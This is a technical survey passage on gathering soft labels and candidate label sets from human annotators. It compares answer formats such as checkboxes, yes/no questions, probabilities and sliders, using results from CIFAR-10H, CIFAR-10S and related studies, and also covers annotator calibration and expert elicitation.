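Nobody can observe a model's true error rate when the right answers are hidden in sets. But it is possible to count how often the model's answer falls outside the set, and that count limits the true error. When the model is wrong, its answer lies inside the set with a probability of at most ε, so it falls outside with a probability of at least 1 − ε. As long as every set contains the right answer, this gives:

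true error ≤ (share of answers outside the set) / (1 − ε)

If 5% of the model's answers fall outside their sets, the true error is at most 10% when ε is 0.5 and at most 50% when ε is 0.9. When ε is 1, the formula gives no limit.

Set size alone does not determine ε. With ten classes and one right and one wrong answer in every set, ε can be as low as 1/9 if the wrong answer varies at random, or as high as 1 if it is always the same. Cour and colleagues tested this on photographs of ten people, giving each photograph the right name and one wrong name. The error rose significantly as the wrong name became more predictable.

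In a more natural test, on the series *Lost*, the average face had about two possible names. With 16 characters, the model named 14% of the faces wrongly, compared with 53% when choosing at random from each face's possible names. It had particular trouble telling apart two brothers, Charlie and Liam Pace, who often appear together.

If ε is high for only a small fraction δ of items, a designer can calculate the limit on the true error using the lower ε of the remaining items, then add δ. For example, if ε is 0.2 on 95% of items and 5% of answers are outside their sets, the true error is at most 0.05/0.8 + 0.05, or about 11%. The designer can therefore tolerate some coyotes that everyone also calls wolves, as long as most coyotes don't look like wolves.

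A model can also resolve some ties that a vote cannot, because it learns from many items at once. Suppose one photograph has the set {coyote, wolf} and a similar photograph has {coyote, dog}. A vote on each photograph ends in a tie, but a model that treats the photographs alike will favour coyote, the only class in both sets. *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (2020) introduced PRODEN, a widely used method of this kind, which divides the weight within each set in proportion to the model's current predictions. If the model gives coyote 0.3 and wolf 0.1, their weights in the set {coyote, wolf} become 0.75 and 0.25. PRODEN updates these weights during training.

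In one test, the program added only classes similar to the true one, with a probability that rose from 0.5 to 0.9. PRODEN's accuracy fell less than that of the competing methods. PRODEN still needs the sets to vary, because if wolf and coyote always appear together, the sets provide no basis for shifting weight from one to the other.

*Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) shows that the right answer can sometimes be recovered even when ε is 1. In its example, every item of class 2 has the set {1, 2}. If items of class 1 produce a different pattern of sets, the pair itself is evidence for class 2. People might, for instance, mark {coyote, wolf} for coyotes but only {wolf} for wolves. The 1/s rule ignores this pattern and would produce a tie on every coyote. To use the pattern, the designer needs some items with known answers to learn what people tend to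 mark for each class.

### Candidate sets from real people

Most research on partial labels has not asked people for candidate sets. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) describes eleven real-world datasets. Nine are older, and their candidates mostly come from sources such as captions and web tags. In one of them, the candidates for a syllable of bird song are the species heard in the same ten-second recording.

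Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, filled part of this gap with PLCIFAR10. They asked ten crowd workers to label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and let them tick up to six of the ten classes. The workers returned 502,190 sets containing 712,109 labels, an average of only about 1.4 labels per set.

The team built two training sets from these answers. The first labeled each image with every class that any of its workers had ticked, and the second used only the largest set ticked by a single worker. The table shows the results for three ways of training the same network.

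| | All ticked classes | Largest single set |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of classes | 4.87 | 3.49 |
| Images whose set lacks the right answer | 0.13% | 17.56% |
| Accuracy with PRODEN | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy with ABS-GCE, which averages the loss over the set | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy with EXP, which assumes a model of how the sets arise | 10.0% | 63.9% |

The largest set from a single worker missed the right answer on more than one image in six, even though it was over twice as long as a typical set. This is probably because the worker who ticks the most classes is often confused or careless. A long list from one person is therefore less likely to contain the right answer than a list of the same length from several people.

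The benefit of coverage depended heavily on the training method. The longer but more complete sets raised accuracy by 11 percentage points with PRODEN but brought no gain with ABS-GCE. With EXP, the model did no better than chance. A designer who plans to collect long lists should choose the training method first, since some methods can't recover from the dilution.

Combining all ticked classes also discards useful information that vote counts would have kept, because a class that nine workers ticked counts no more than a class that one worker ticked. The study did not compare its sets with forced choice or 1/s voting, so it does not show whether candidate voting works better with real people.

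Zhao et al. (2026), in *Holistic Optimal Label Selection for Robust Prompt Learning under Partial Labels*, varied the size of the sets by adding wrong classes at random, using 200 eye scans in four classes. Accuracy was 81.8% with one class per set, 84.8% with two, 42.4% with three and 9.1% with four. The drop to 9.1% is unsurprising because a set of all four classes contains no information. The rise from one class to two means little, because all four percentages are multiples of 1/33, which suggests a test set of only 33 images, and the rise would then be a single image.

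Human annotators also don't choose wrong answers at random. They tend to add the class most easily confused with the right one. Rahmani, Hashemi and Etemad (2025), in *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning*, tested nine training methods on heart recordings. Some candidate sets came from real disagreements between clinicians. To others, the researchers added wrong diagnoses, chosen either at random or for their clinical similarity to the right one. Methods built for candidate sets generally did better than standard training, but the robustness of each method varied substantially with both the type and the amount of ambiguity. A limit that works with random wrong answers may therefore be too high for human annotators.

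### Paying people to stop in time

Workers who earn the same whatever they tick can tick every class and move on. Shah and colleagues propose a payment rule that discourages this. The designer mixes in some questions with known answers and bases a bonus on them. A worker who ticks only the right class on all of these questions earns the full bonus. Each wrong class ticked reduces the bonus by a fixed fraction, ρ, and leaving out the right class on any of them reduces it to zero.

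Suppose a photograph shows either a coyote, a wolf or a dog, and a worker gives them probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The next table shows the share of the bonus the worker can expect if this is the only known question.

| Classes ticked | Expected bonus, ρ = 0.1 | Expected bonus, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 70% | 70% |
| Coyote, wolf | 95% × 0.9 = 85.5% | 95% × 0.7 = 66.5% |
| Coyote, wolf, dog | 100% × 0.81 = 81% | 100% × 0.49 = 49% |

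The worker does best by ticking two classes when ρ is 0.1 and only one when ρ is 0.3. In general, the worker does better by adding a class if it makes up more than a fraction ρ of the total probability of the enlarged set. By choosing ρ, the designer can control the length of the lists without setting a fixed limit, so people can give one answer on clear items and several on doubtful ones.

Shah and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make people list every class they consider possible, however unlikely. Their own rule works only if people never give a class a probability above zero but below ρ. Under that assumption, they show that no other rule gives workers the right incentive while paying as little to someone who ticks everything. But the rule is harsh, since a worker who misses one answer loses the whole bonus. It also relies on workers understanding how their choices affect their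 expected pay.

### How much softness helps

Candidate sets give equal weight to every class they contain. A designer can ask for finer distinctions but must still decide how many classes to include. The most direct human evidence comes from Sucholutsky and colleagues, who compared several kinds of label, including CIFAR-10H, for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and collected two new kinds.

For CIFAR-10DS, annotators saw an image with ten sliders, one per class, and set each between 0 and 1 according to how well the class matched the image. The team aimed for about ten people per image and collected over 500,000 judgements. For CIFAR-10T, 1,759 people saw an image together with its true class and rated how typical it was of that class. The team treated the rating as the probability of the true class and divided the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes.

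In one test, Sucholutsky and colleagues checked how well the labels reflected human perception. They collected 49,500 similarity ratings for pairs drawn from two groups of 100 mostly ambiguous images, then estimated the same similarities from each kind of label. The match generally improved as labels became softer, up to what the paper calls a "sweet spot", and then got worse. Smoothing hard labels did not improve it. They suspect that the match got worse past the sweet spot partly because people make more errors when they give softer labels.

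Image classifiers showed the same pattern as the simulated digit-counting task. On photographs much like the training images, cross-entropy improved with moderately soft labels and worsened with softer ones. On less familiar photographs, the dense slider labels became more competitive, although they were the noisiest of all.

The team also varied how many classes could carry uncertainty. They had direct top-two answers for 1,000 images. For the other 9,000, they kept only the highest two, three or four sliders, or all ten. The table shows the cross-entropy, where lower is better. The photographs in CINIC-10 and ImageNet-Far are less familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

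| Classes kept per label | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Labels with two classes were enough for familiar photographs, and labels with four did best on unfamiliar ones. Labels with all ten did worst in every case, though the gap was much smaller on ImageNet-Far than on CIFAR-10. These dense labels therefore seem to contain useful information about the third and fourth choices, but also a lot of noise about the remaining six.

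Noise from small slider values adds up. Suppose an annotator sets the right class to 0.9 and leaves each of the other nine at 0.025. If the designer divides every value by the total of 1.125, the right class gets 0.8 and the wrong ones share 0.2, even though each of their sliders was set close to zero.

The team removed the extra classes after people had set all ten sliders, which limits the comparison as a guide to choosing a format. Annotators asked to name only two or four classes might think about them differently, and would probably work faster.

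Softness should matter most when training examples are scarce, according to the paper's theory of how much information each type of label carries. The team tested this with 80 and then 8 training images per class. The table again shows cross-entropy.

| Training labels | 80 images per class | 8 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Hard labels, light smoothing | 1.73 | 2.19 |
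| Hard labels, heavy smoothing | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10H | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Top-two labels for 1,000 images, hard labels for the rest | 1.68 | 2.15 |
| Top-two labels for 1,000 images, highest two sliders for the rest | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10DS | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10T | 2.10 | 2.25 |

Every kind of soft label except CIFAR-10T beat the original hard labels, but label smoothing came close to the best results without any extra annotation. With 80 images per class, heavy smoothing improved the score by 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the best soft labels. With eight images per class, it improved the score by 0.07, compared with 0.08 for the best. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability scores 2.30, so with eight images per class every model was only slightly better than guessing. These results support softening labels when data is scarce, but they are weak evidence for paying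 people to do it.

CIFAR-10T did worse than hard labels, probably because typicality is a poor measure of doubt. A dog of an unusual breed may be very untypical, but nobody would mistake it for a truck. Moving some of the probability from "dog" to "truck" softens the label without describing any real confusion.

### Measuring coverage and set size in a pilot

Before setting a limit, the designer can run a pilot to find out how good people's second and third answers are. The pilot needs items with trusted answers, because measuring coverage requires knowing the right class. A majority vote from the same annotators is a poor substitute because it makes coverage look too high, since the answers being tested also determine what counts as right.

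About 400 randomly chosen items with eight annotators each should be enough for a first estimate. Annotators tick up to four classes, starting with the most likely, and the software records the order. The designer can then cut each list after the first, second or third answer and calculate coverage and average set size for each limit from the same data. A smaller group should give only one answer per item, to check that first ticks match forced-choice answers.

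Here is what the results might look like for a task with ten classes.

| Limit | Average set size | Coverage | Added answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 70% | |
| 2 | 1.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 91% | 15% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 91.5% | 5% |

The last column divides the gain in coverage by the increase in average set size. Allowing a second answer adds an average of 0.4 answers per set and 18 percentage points of coverage, so 45% of second answers are right. Only 5% of fourth answers are right, and the rest put weight on a wrong class. With 400 items, coverage near 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the gain from a third answer is uncertain if the designer compares separate groups. Cutting the same lists at different lengths gives a more precise comparison.

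To choose the limit, the designer needs to know accuracy as well as coverage, and should measure it by applying the 1/s rule at each limit and counting how often the winning class is right. The comparison should use groups that take the same total time. If a set takes one and a half times as long as a forced choice, four annotators who give sets take as much time as six who make forced choices, so the designer can draw random groups of those sizes from the pilot and compare their accuracy.

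The pilot should also record which wrong classes appear most often with each right one. If 90% of the sets for coyotes also contain wolf, a higher limit will not help, and extra annotators may only produce more ties. The designer should instead ask annotators which of the two is more likely, or how likely each one is. If the wrong classes vary from one annotator to the next, candidate sets should work well.

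A sensible limit on the number of answers is the lowest one whose voting accuracy is within the margin of error of the best when each limit is tested at the same cost. If the model will be used on unfamiliar material, the slider results are a reason to test three or four answers even if two are enough on the pilot items. The designer can train one model on each version of the labels and compare the models on items from a different source.

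## Choosing the answer format

A designer who limits the number of answers must still decide how annotators give them. They might click a class, tick boxes, type percentages or move sliders, and each format records a different part of what they think. Suppose a task has ten animal classes. An annotator thinks a photograph is 55% likely to show a coyote, 35% a wolf and 10% a dog, and she rules out the other seven. The table shows how she might answer in six formats, with a rough time per item and the main weakness of each.

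| Format | Her answer | Time per item | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Coyote | 1.8 seconds | Hides doubt that everyone shares |
| One answer with a confidence | Coyote, 55% | About 13 seconds (estimate) | Leaves the alternatives unknown |
| Select all that apply | Coyote, wolf and perhaps dog | About 1.3 times as long as one answer | People stop early, and an empty box is ambiguous |
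| Yes, no or unsure for every class | Unsure for coyote, wolf and dog, no for the rest | About 12 seconds | Slow with many classes, and may attract too many yeses |
| Top two with probabilities, plus exclusions | Coyote 55%, wolf 35%, seven classes ruled out | 32 seconds | Slow, and people contradict themselves |
| A slider for every class | 55, 35, 10 and seven zeros | Varies widely | Small careless values add up |

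The times come from different tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The 1.8 and 32 seconds are medians for the same CIFAR-10 photographs, and Collins and colleagues estimated the 13 seconds from the 32-second median. The 12 seconds comes from the digit study by Pavlovic and colleagues, where the median session, including instructions and checks, took 14.6 minutes for about 70 images. The checkbox ratio comes from an experiment with photographs of faces, and the slider entry comes from a study of animal photographs. A bar chart that annotators adjust, as in the UElic interface, can record the same information as a set of sliders.

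### Checkboxes or a yes/no question for every class

Checkboxes and yes/no questions both let an annotator mark several classes. With yes/no questions she has to respond to every class, while with checkboxes she can stop at any point. Survey researchers, who have compared the two for decades, call the yes/no version "forced choice", a term that in labelling usually means picking exactly one class.

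With checkboxes, people can finish the question without reading the whole list. They may tick the first option or two that they can justify, then move on. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) tested the idea in 16 comparisons between checkboxes and a yes/no question for each option, using two web surveys and a paper survey of students at Washington State University. The questions offered 9 to 15 options, such as places to buy food on campus. Students marked an average of 4.1 options with checkboxes and 5.0 with yes/no questions. In the web surveys, the yes/no questions took two and a half times as long on average.

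Students who spent longer than average on the checkboxes ticked 5.6 options, against 3.7 for the others. People with more to tick may simply need more time, but that doesn't easily explain the effect of list order. Smyth and colleagues showed some lists in both their original and reversed order. Options in the first three positions attracted significantly more ticks than options in the last three on eight of ten questions among the faster students, but on only one among the slower students. In a labelling task, a hurried annotator who sees "wolf" near the top of the list may tick it and stop before reaching "coyote".

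An empty checkbox is also hard to interpret, because the annotator may have rejected the class, been undecided about it or overlooked it. A designer who later has to assign leftover probability cannot tell which of these happened.

The extra yeses might still be false, because some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, tried to rule this out by asking about unpleasant experiences, which people have little reason to invent. They randomly assigned 4,581 American adults to one of the two formats. More people reported each of the 12 experiences with yes/no questions, by an average of 8 percentage points. For example, 52% said that a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 36% who ticked the corresponding box. Lau and Kennedy conclude that the yes/no answers are more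 accurate, which is plausible, but they had no records to check the answers against.

The evidence on list order is weaker. When a question about personality traits used checkboxes, respondents ticked the first option 14 percentage points more often than the last, while yes/no questions showed no such effect. On the questions about unpleasant experiences, the order effect was about the same in both formats. The format also barely changed which experiences respondents reported most often. If a designer only wants to know which classes people confuse most often, checkboxes will probably be enough.

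*Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* defends checkboxes with two experiments in which people marked the shopping websites they had used. In the first, with 201 people, both formats appeared as compact grids, and people selected 54% of the options in each. In the second, with 260 people, each yes/no question appeared separately. People selected 58.5% of the options with yes/no questions and 55.4% with checkboxes, a difference that could easily be chance. Most participants preferred checkboxes, by 72% to 13% in the first experiment and 62% to 17% in the second. Preference matters for labelling because annotators who dislike a task may leave or become careless.

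These experiments used lists of only four and six familiar websites, so people had little reason to stop early. The article also argues that most earlier differences were too small to matter, but it understates the one found by Smyth and colleagues. It puts that difference at less than one percentage point by dividing the average number of ticks per question by the total number of options in all the surveys. The questions had about 12 options each, so the difference is about 7 percentage points, close to the one Lau and Kennedy found.

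The largest difference in the article's review is 24 percentage points, from Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*. They asked a sample of British adults which of eight measures would reduce poverty and which of eight things they liked about their neighbourhood. They warn that some factors may limit the quality of yes/no answers. People can easily say yes when asked whether investing in job creation would reduce poverty, so part of such a large difference may come from people simply agreeing with the question.

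None of these surveys shows how the extra yeses would affect a label. Several options on a survey list can be true of the same person, and several ratings of a chatbot's reply can be acceptable, but a photograph of one animal has only one right class. If the animal is a coyote, an extra yes for coyote raises coverage, while an extra yes for fox dilutes the label.

Speed is the best argument for checkboxes. If yes/no questions take two and a half times as long, five people can tick boxes in the time two people need to answer for every class. The software can also shuffle the classes for each annotator, so that people who stop early miss different ones. Checkboxes in shuffled order are therefore a reasonable choice with five or more annotators per item. Shuffling helps much less when only one or two specialists see each item, because nobody else marks the classes they miss. Yes/no questions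 are then safer, as long as the list of classes is short.

Pavlovic and colleagues chose yes/no questions for their digits partly because of this survey research and partly because they doubted that people could state their confidence accurately in numbers. They added "unsure" so that annotators could express doubt about a digit without rejecting it. Annotators could also answer "no" to all ten digits to mark an image as not a digit, which they could not have done if they had to choose exactly one. The team tried counting "unsure" as a full "yes" and as half a "yes", and the choice made little difference to the trained models.

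### Six detailed answers or fifty simple ones

In 2022, Collins and colleagues built CIFAR-10S to find out whether a few annotators who give probabilities can replace many who each pick one class. They recruited 248 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. All lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. The study used 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, of which 886 had the most divided votes in CIFAR-10H and 114 were clear. Each participant saw 27 photographs, including two repeats to check attention and consistency, and answered three questions about each:

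1. Which class is most probable, and how probable is it, from 0 to 100?
2. Which class is second most probable, and how probable is it? (This question was optional.)
3. Which classes is the image definitely not?

The team limited the format to two classes because the votes for about 77% of the CIFAR-10H images fell on only two. The instructions also asked participants to consider how 100 crowd workers might respond. This makes the answers harder to interpret, since a participant who answered 70% could have meant her own confidence or the share of workers she expected to agree with her.

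Some participants made errors that a simpler format would not allow, such as ruling out the class they had just chosen or entering a probability above 100. The team excluded people who did this repeatedly. The remaining answers were fairly consistent. When a photograph came up again, about 7% of people changed their top class, and those who kept it changed their stated probability by an average of 6%.

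The study produced 6,200 soft labels, or about six per photograph, compared with 51 votes per photograph in CIFAR-10H. The top answer matched the original CIFAR-10 label about 84% of the time, and the top two contained it 92% of the time, so the second answer was the original label in about half of the cases where the first was not. CIFAR-10H annotators were right about 95% of the time, but that figure covers all 10,000 images and leaves out workers with low accuracy, so the difference is not evidence that the longer form made annotators less accurate.

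Collins and colleagues then trained three kinds of image classifier, five times each. Each model learned from 900 photographs with soft labels and 6,100 others with their original hard labels. Only the labels for the 900 photographs vary. The next table shows results on 3,000 held-out photographs, scored against the CIFAR-10H labels. The attack is the single-step attack that Peterson and colleagues used. Lower numbers are better on every measure.

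| Labels for the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.026 | 0.277 | 15.5 |
| Equal probability for all ten classes | 1.599 | 0.203 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10H, averaged | 1.325 | 0.201 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10S, averaged | 1.369 | 0.203 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10H, one annotator at a time | 1.293 | 0.194 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10S, one annotator at a time | 1.281 | 0.184 | 8.4 |

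Six detailed answers worked about as well as 51 simple ones. CIFAR-10S did slightly worse than CIFAR-10H with averaged labels and slightly better with one annotator at a time. The paper calls that improvement substantial, but the 95% intervals overlap on every measure.

The paper discusses the second row too little. Labels with equal probabilities contain no information about the photographs, yet they achieved about 60% of the cross-entropy improvement that averaged CIFAR-10H labels achieved over hard labels. They also matched the human labels on calibration error. The 900 photographs are mostly ambiguous, so just making the model less certain about them helps a lot. Label smoothing reached a cross-entropy of 1.368, with a lower calibration error (0.175) and a lower loss under attack (7.0) than the human labels. On 100 held-out photographs scored against the CIFAR-10S labels, human soft labels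 had a clearer advantage over smoothing in cross-entropy (2.355 against 2.674). Human answers seem to help most when the model has to predict which other classes people would consider.

Detailed answers have a larger advantage when there are fewer annotators. With two annotators per photograph, the loss under attack was 11.6 for CIFAR-10S's detailed answers and 14.2 for CIFAR-10H's votes. With one annotator, the losses were 12.6 and 19.2. A single CIFAR-10H vote is a hard label, so the one-annotator result repeats the comparison between hard and soft labels. On the CIFAR-10S test labels, one detailed answer also gave a lower calibration error than one vote (0.38 against 0.45), although the intervals overlap.

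CIFAR-10S, which used the detailed format, needed about an eighth as many annotators per photograph as CIFAR-10H but roughly twice as much labour. Its six annotators took 32 seconds each, or 192 seconds per photograph, whereas the 51 annotators for CIFAR-10H took 1.8 seconds each, or 92 seconds per photograph. The figure for CIFAR-10H leaves out the time workers spent on practice, but this is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage once time is counted. The method makes the most sense when suitable annotators are hard to find, for instance when only a few specialists can read a scan.

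### Are the probabilities worth asking for?

Typing numbers and marking impossible classes may take up much of the 32 seconds. To find out which parts of the answer were useful, Collins and colleagues built simpler labels that left some parts out. Here are the results, with the estimated total time for all six annotators.

| What the label uses | Estimated time | Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10H test labels | Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10S test labels |
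|---|---|---|---|
| Top class with its probability | 77 seconds | 1.320 | 2.512 |
| Top class with its probability, plus exclusions | 115 seconds | 1.299 | 2.501 |
| Top two classes, equally weighted | 77 seconds | 1.300 | 2.448 |
| Top two with probabilities | 154 seconds | 1.287 | 2.437 |
| Top two with probabilities, plus exclusions | 192 seconds | 1.281 | 2.355 |

On the CIFAR-10H test labels, the full answers scored 1.281 and the two bare choices 1.300, each with a margin of 0.06 either way. The intervals overlap almost completely, so these results give little support to the paper's conclusion that probabilities provide a useful signal beyond the choice of two classes. Some of the intervals' width probably comes from differences between the three kinds of network they pool. A comparison within each kind might detect a small benefit, but 0.019 is a small improvement for answers estimated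 to take more than twice as long.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since the full answers contain both probabilities and exclusions. Adding only the probabilities lowers the cross-entropy from 1.300 to 1.287. On the CIFAR-10S test labels, adding the probabilities lowers it from 2.448 to 2.437, and then adding the exclusions lowers it to 2.355. Most of the improvement on that test comes from the exclusions, but the test may overstate their benefit because the team built the 100 test labels from the same kind of answer, exclusions included.

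The times are less certain than they look, because the team measured only the time for the whole form, 32 seconds. It divided this by the form's five inputs, assuming that each took the same time, to get 6.4 seconds per input. At that rate, two inputs from each of six annotators take 77 seconds. But 6.4 seconds is probably too long for a simple choice, since the CIFAR-10H workers picked a class in 1.8 seconds. Marking exclusions also counts as one input, although it can mean ticking eight boxes. Choosing two classes without giving numbers may therefore save even more time than the table shows.

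The simpler labels also come from people who completed the whole form. Someone who has just thought about percentages and impossible classes may choose a better second class than someone who only has to name two. A fair test would give each format to a different group and time each group.

Chung, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, compared four answer formats with 1,960 crowd workers. The workers judged how positive or negative the facial expressions in photographs were, on a scale of five labels. The 40 test photographs were the most ambiguous in a larger collection. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to pick one label, tick all plausible labels, rank the plausible labels, or divide 100 tokens among the labels. Each format had two versions, one in which workers gave their own view and one in which they predicted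 what other workers would choose. The researchers collected 30 answers per photograph for each of the eight versions.

The aim was to reproduce the spread of 50 single answers from a separate group of workers. Error was measured as how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the estimate into that spread. For individual answers, every richer format had lower error than picking one label, and ticking all the labels that others would choose had the lowest. Dividing tokens among the labels took longer but was less accurate, because workers tended to put most of their tokens on a few labels.

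When Chung and colleagues limited every format to the time needed for four single answers, only the two checkbox versions beat picking one label. When workers used checkboxes to predict others' choices, their answers matched ten single answers with 40% fewer workers and 21.4% less total time, so each checkbox answer took about 1.3 times as long as a single one. Ranking took longer than ticking. The two interfaces were almost identical, and the software recorded the ranking from the order of the clicks, so the extra time probably went on deciding the order.

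Every worker also had to write a reason for each answer, which takes time in any format. Without that step, the richer formats would probably look slower relative to a single answer. The target was also a distribution of votes, which can differ from how unsure each person is. Even so, this is better evidence about how long each format takes than the CIFAR-10S comparison, because different people used each format and the researchers measured the time. It suggests that a designer who wants to predict the spread of votes should try checkboxes before asking for numbers.

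When annotators share the same doubt, they tick the same checkboxes and the classes tie. Asking for probabilities can break these ties, but so can asking which class is more likely, which takes less typing. The designer needs percentages only if the size of the doubt matters, for example if the model must distinguish cases where annotators are 55% sure from cases where they are 90% sure.

### A slider for every class

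Sliders avoid the problem of leftover probability, because the annotator sets a value for every class. *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024) used them for 15 kinds of animal in four groups of lookalikes. Twenty student assistants gave over 52,000 answers, five for each of about 10,500 photographs. Only the relative positions of the sliders mattered, so 20 and 10 meant the same as 80 and 40. Zero meant the annotator was certain the photograph did not show that animal.

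The annotators' top answers were right about 67% of the time. Higher stated likelihoods generally went with higher accuracy, although people were overconfident when they were nearly certain. The slider values therefore helped show which answers to trust, and Herde and colleagues tested whether using them could improve a model. They trained one version on majority votes and another on votes weighted by slider value, using different subsets of the answers.

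| Answers used for training | Change in accuracy from using the sliders |
|---|---|
| One random answer per photograph | −0.7 points |
| Two random answers | +2.2 points |
| Varying number of random answers | +1.5 points |
| All answers (about five per photograph) | +0.8 points |
| One answer, wrong if possible | +9.0 points |
| Two answers, wrong if possible | +8.4 points |

The large gains in the last two rows come from an artificial situation, in which the researchers kept the worst answers for each photograph. With randomly chosen answers, the sliders helped by at most about two points, and with a single answer they made the result slightly worse.

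In the same study, estimating how reliable each annotator is can improve accuracy without asking annotators for more than ordinary class labels. With all the answers, training on majority votes gave an accuracy of 80.3%, while the best methods that estimate reliability reached 84.2%. These methods also need a record of who gave each label, which is easy to keep. They benefited from an unusually large number of labels per annotator, about 2,600. A crowd worker who labels 25 photographs gives them much less to learn from, and the slider values may then be more useful by comparison.

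Sliders also work well only if annotators choose zero when they mean zero. Small careless values probably weakened the ten-slider labels that Sucholutsky and colleagues collected. Starting every slider at zero can reduce this problem, because an annotator who is sure then moves only one. A reset button would also help, since it is hard to drag a slider back to exactly zero.

### Hundreds of classes

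Some formats that work with ten classes become impractical with hundreds. Annotators in the digit study needed about 12.5 seconds to answer yes, no or unsure for ten classes. At the same pace, 200 bird species would take more than four minutes per photograph. Sliders have the same problem. Collins and colleagues also doubt that anyone would mark every impossible class on a list of hundreds or thousands, so the exclusions in CIFAR-10S would not work either.

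With checkboxes, annotators can leave most classes blank, but they still have to scan the list. If they tend to stop early with 15 options, they are unlikely to read 200 carefully. Asking for one answer, one answer with a confidence, or the top two with probabilities remains practical for long lists because the number of inputs doesn't change. Annotators can find a class by typing the first letters of its name, but then they will give only names they can recall. Someone who knows wolves but has never heard of coyotes will not suggest coyote, even if a list would have prompted the right answer.

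A shorter list can make the detailed formats usable again. In the animal study, annotators mostly confused species within the same group of lookalikes. If a task has 200 species in 20 such groups, the annotator can first choose a group and then answer yes, no or unsure for each of its ten or so species. Even if she also has to answer for every group, she makes at most about 30 decisions instead of 200. A model could also suggest a short list for each photograph, although its suggestions might influence her answers.

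Any short list can leave out the right class, so the annotator needs a "none of these" button. She also needs a way to open a second group, because she may be unsure between classes in different groups. A blurred photograph might show either a small dog or a fox, and if the software lets her open only the dogs, she cannot record that doubt.

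## Getting calibrated answers from people

When annotators state how sure they are, the designer has to check their calibration, as with models, to know how far to trust the numbers. A person is overconfident if only 70% of the answers she calls 80% likely turn out to be right, and underconfident if 95% do. One answer isn't enough to tell, because even a perfectly calibrated person gets one in five of those answers wrong.

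### Overconfidence and difficulty

Psychologists studied calibration long before anyone trained models on soft labels. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed experiments in which people answered questions such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, then gave the probability that they were right. People were overconfident on most tasks. According to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, people who give a 90% probability of being right on moderately difficult questions are typically right 75% of the time.

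The error depends on how hard the questions are. In 16 experiments and sub-experiments that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran, all with two possible answers, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People become less confident as questions get harder, but not by enough, and they are often underconfident on very easy questions. In two tasks, people had almost no useful information when they tried to tell European children's drawings from Asian ones or predict whether a stock would rise or fall. They were right 53% and 47% of the time, respectively, and their stated probabilities showed no calibration.

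This is a problem for labelling because a designer mostly wants soft labels for the ambiguous items, where overconfidence is likely to be worst. Hiring specialists may not solve it. When psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, they got 76% right on both halves and were no better calibrated in their own field. Specialists find fewer items hard because they know more, but they may be as overconfident as anyone else on the items they do find hard.

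Weather forecasters are an encouraging exception, as they are quite well calibrated. They have usually spent years giving probabilities every day and finding out soon afterwards whether they were right.

### What expert elicitation adds

Expert elicitation turns specialists' knowledge of an uncertain quantity, such as future demand for health care, into probabilities. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues reviewed its methods in a 2006 book, *Uncertain Judgements*. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes the biases that the methods are meant to prevent, several of which matter for labelling.

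People tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on his courses how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims, and how likely it was that they had more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher average probabilities for both. A slider that starts at 50 could have the same effect.

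People also spread probability too evenly over the categories they are shown. In a small experiment, participants gave an average probability of 7.7% to China winning fewer than 60 medals at the next summer Olympics. When the form split that range into two categories, participants gave the two a total of 10.4%. Similarly, splitting "dog" into several breeds could raise the total probability that annotators give to dogs.

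People also have trouble with very high probabilities. O'Hagan asked some people to imagine driving a customer to an airport and to name a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed. He asked others for a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Both groups gave an average of about 90 minutes, which suggests that people do not distinguish well between 95% and 99%.

Elicitation methods deal with these biases by slowing people down. In the SHELF method, four to eight experts train on a practice question and review the evidence. Each then privately names the lowest and highest values that seem plausible. The person running the session asks them to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside their range, and to widen the range if they would believe it. Each expert then divides their range into equally likely parts, and the group discusses its differences and agrees on an answer.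 O'Hagan's case study took a whole day with five experts.

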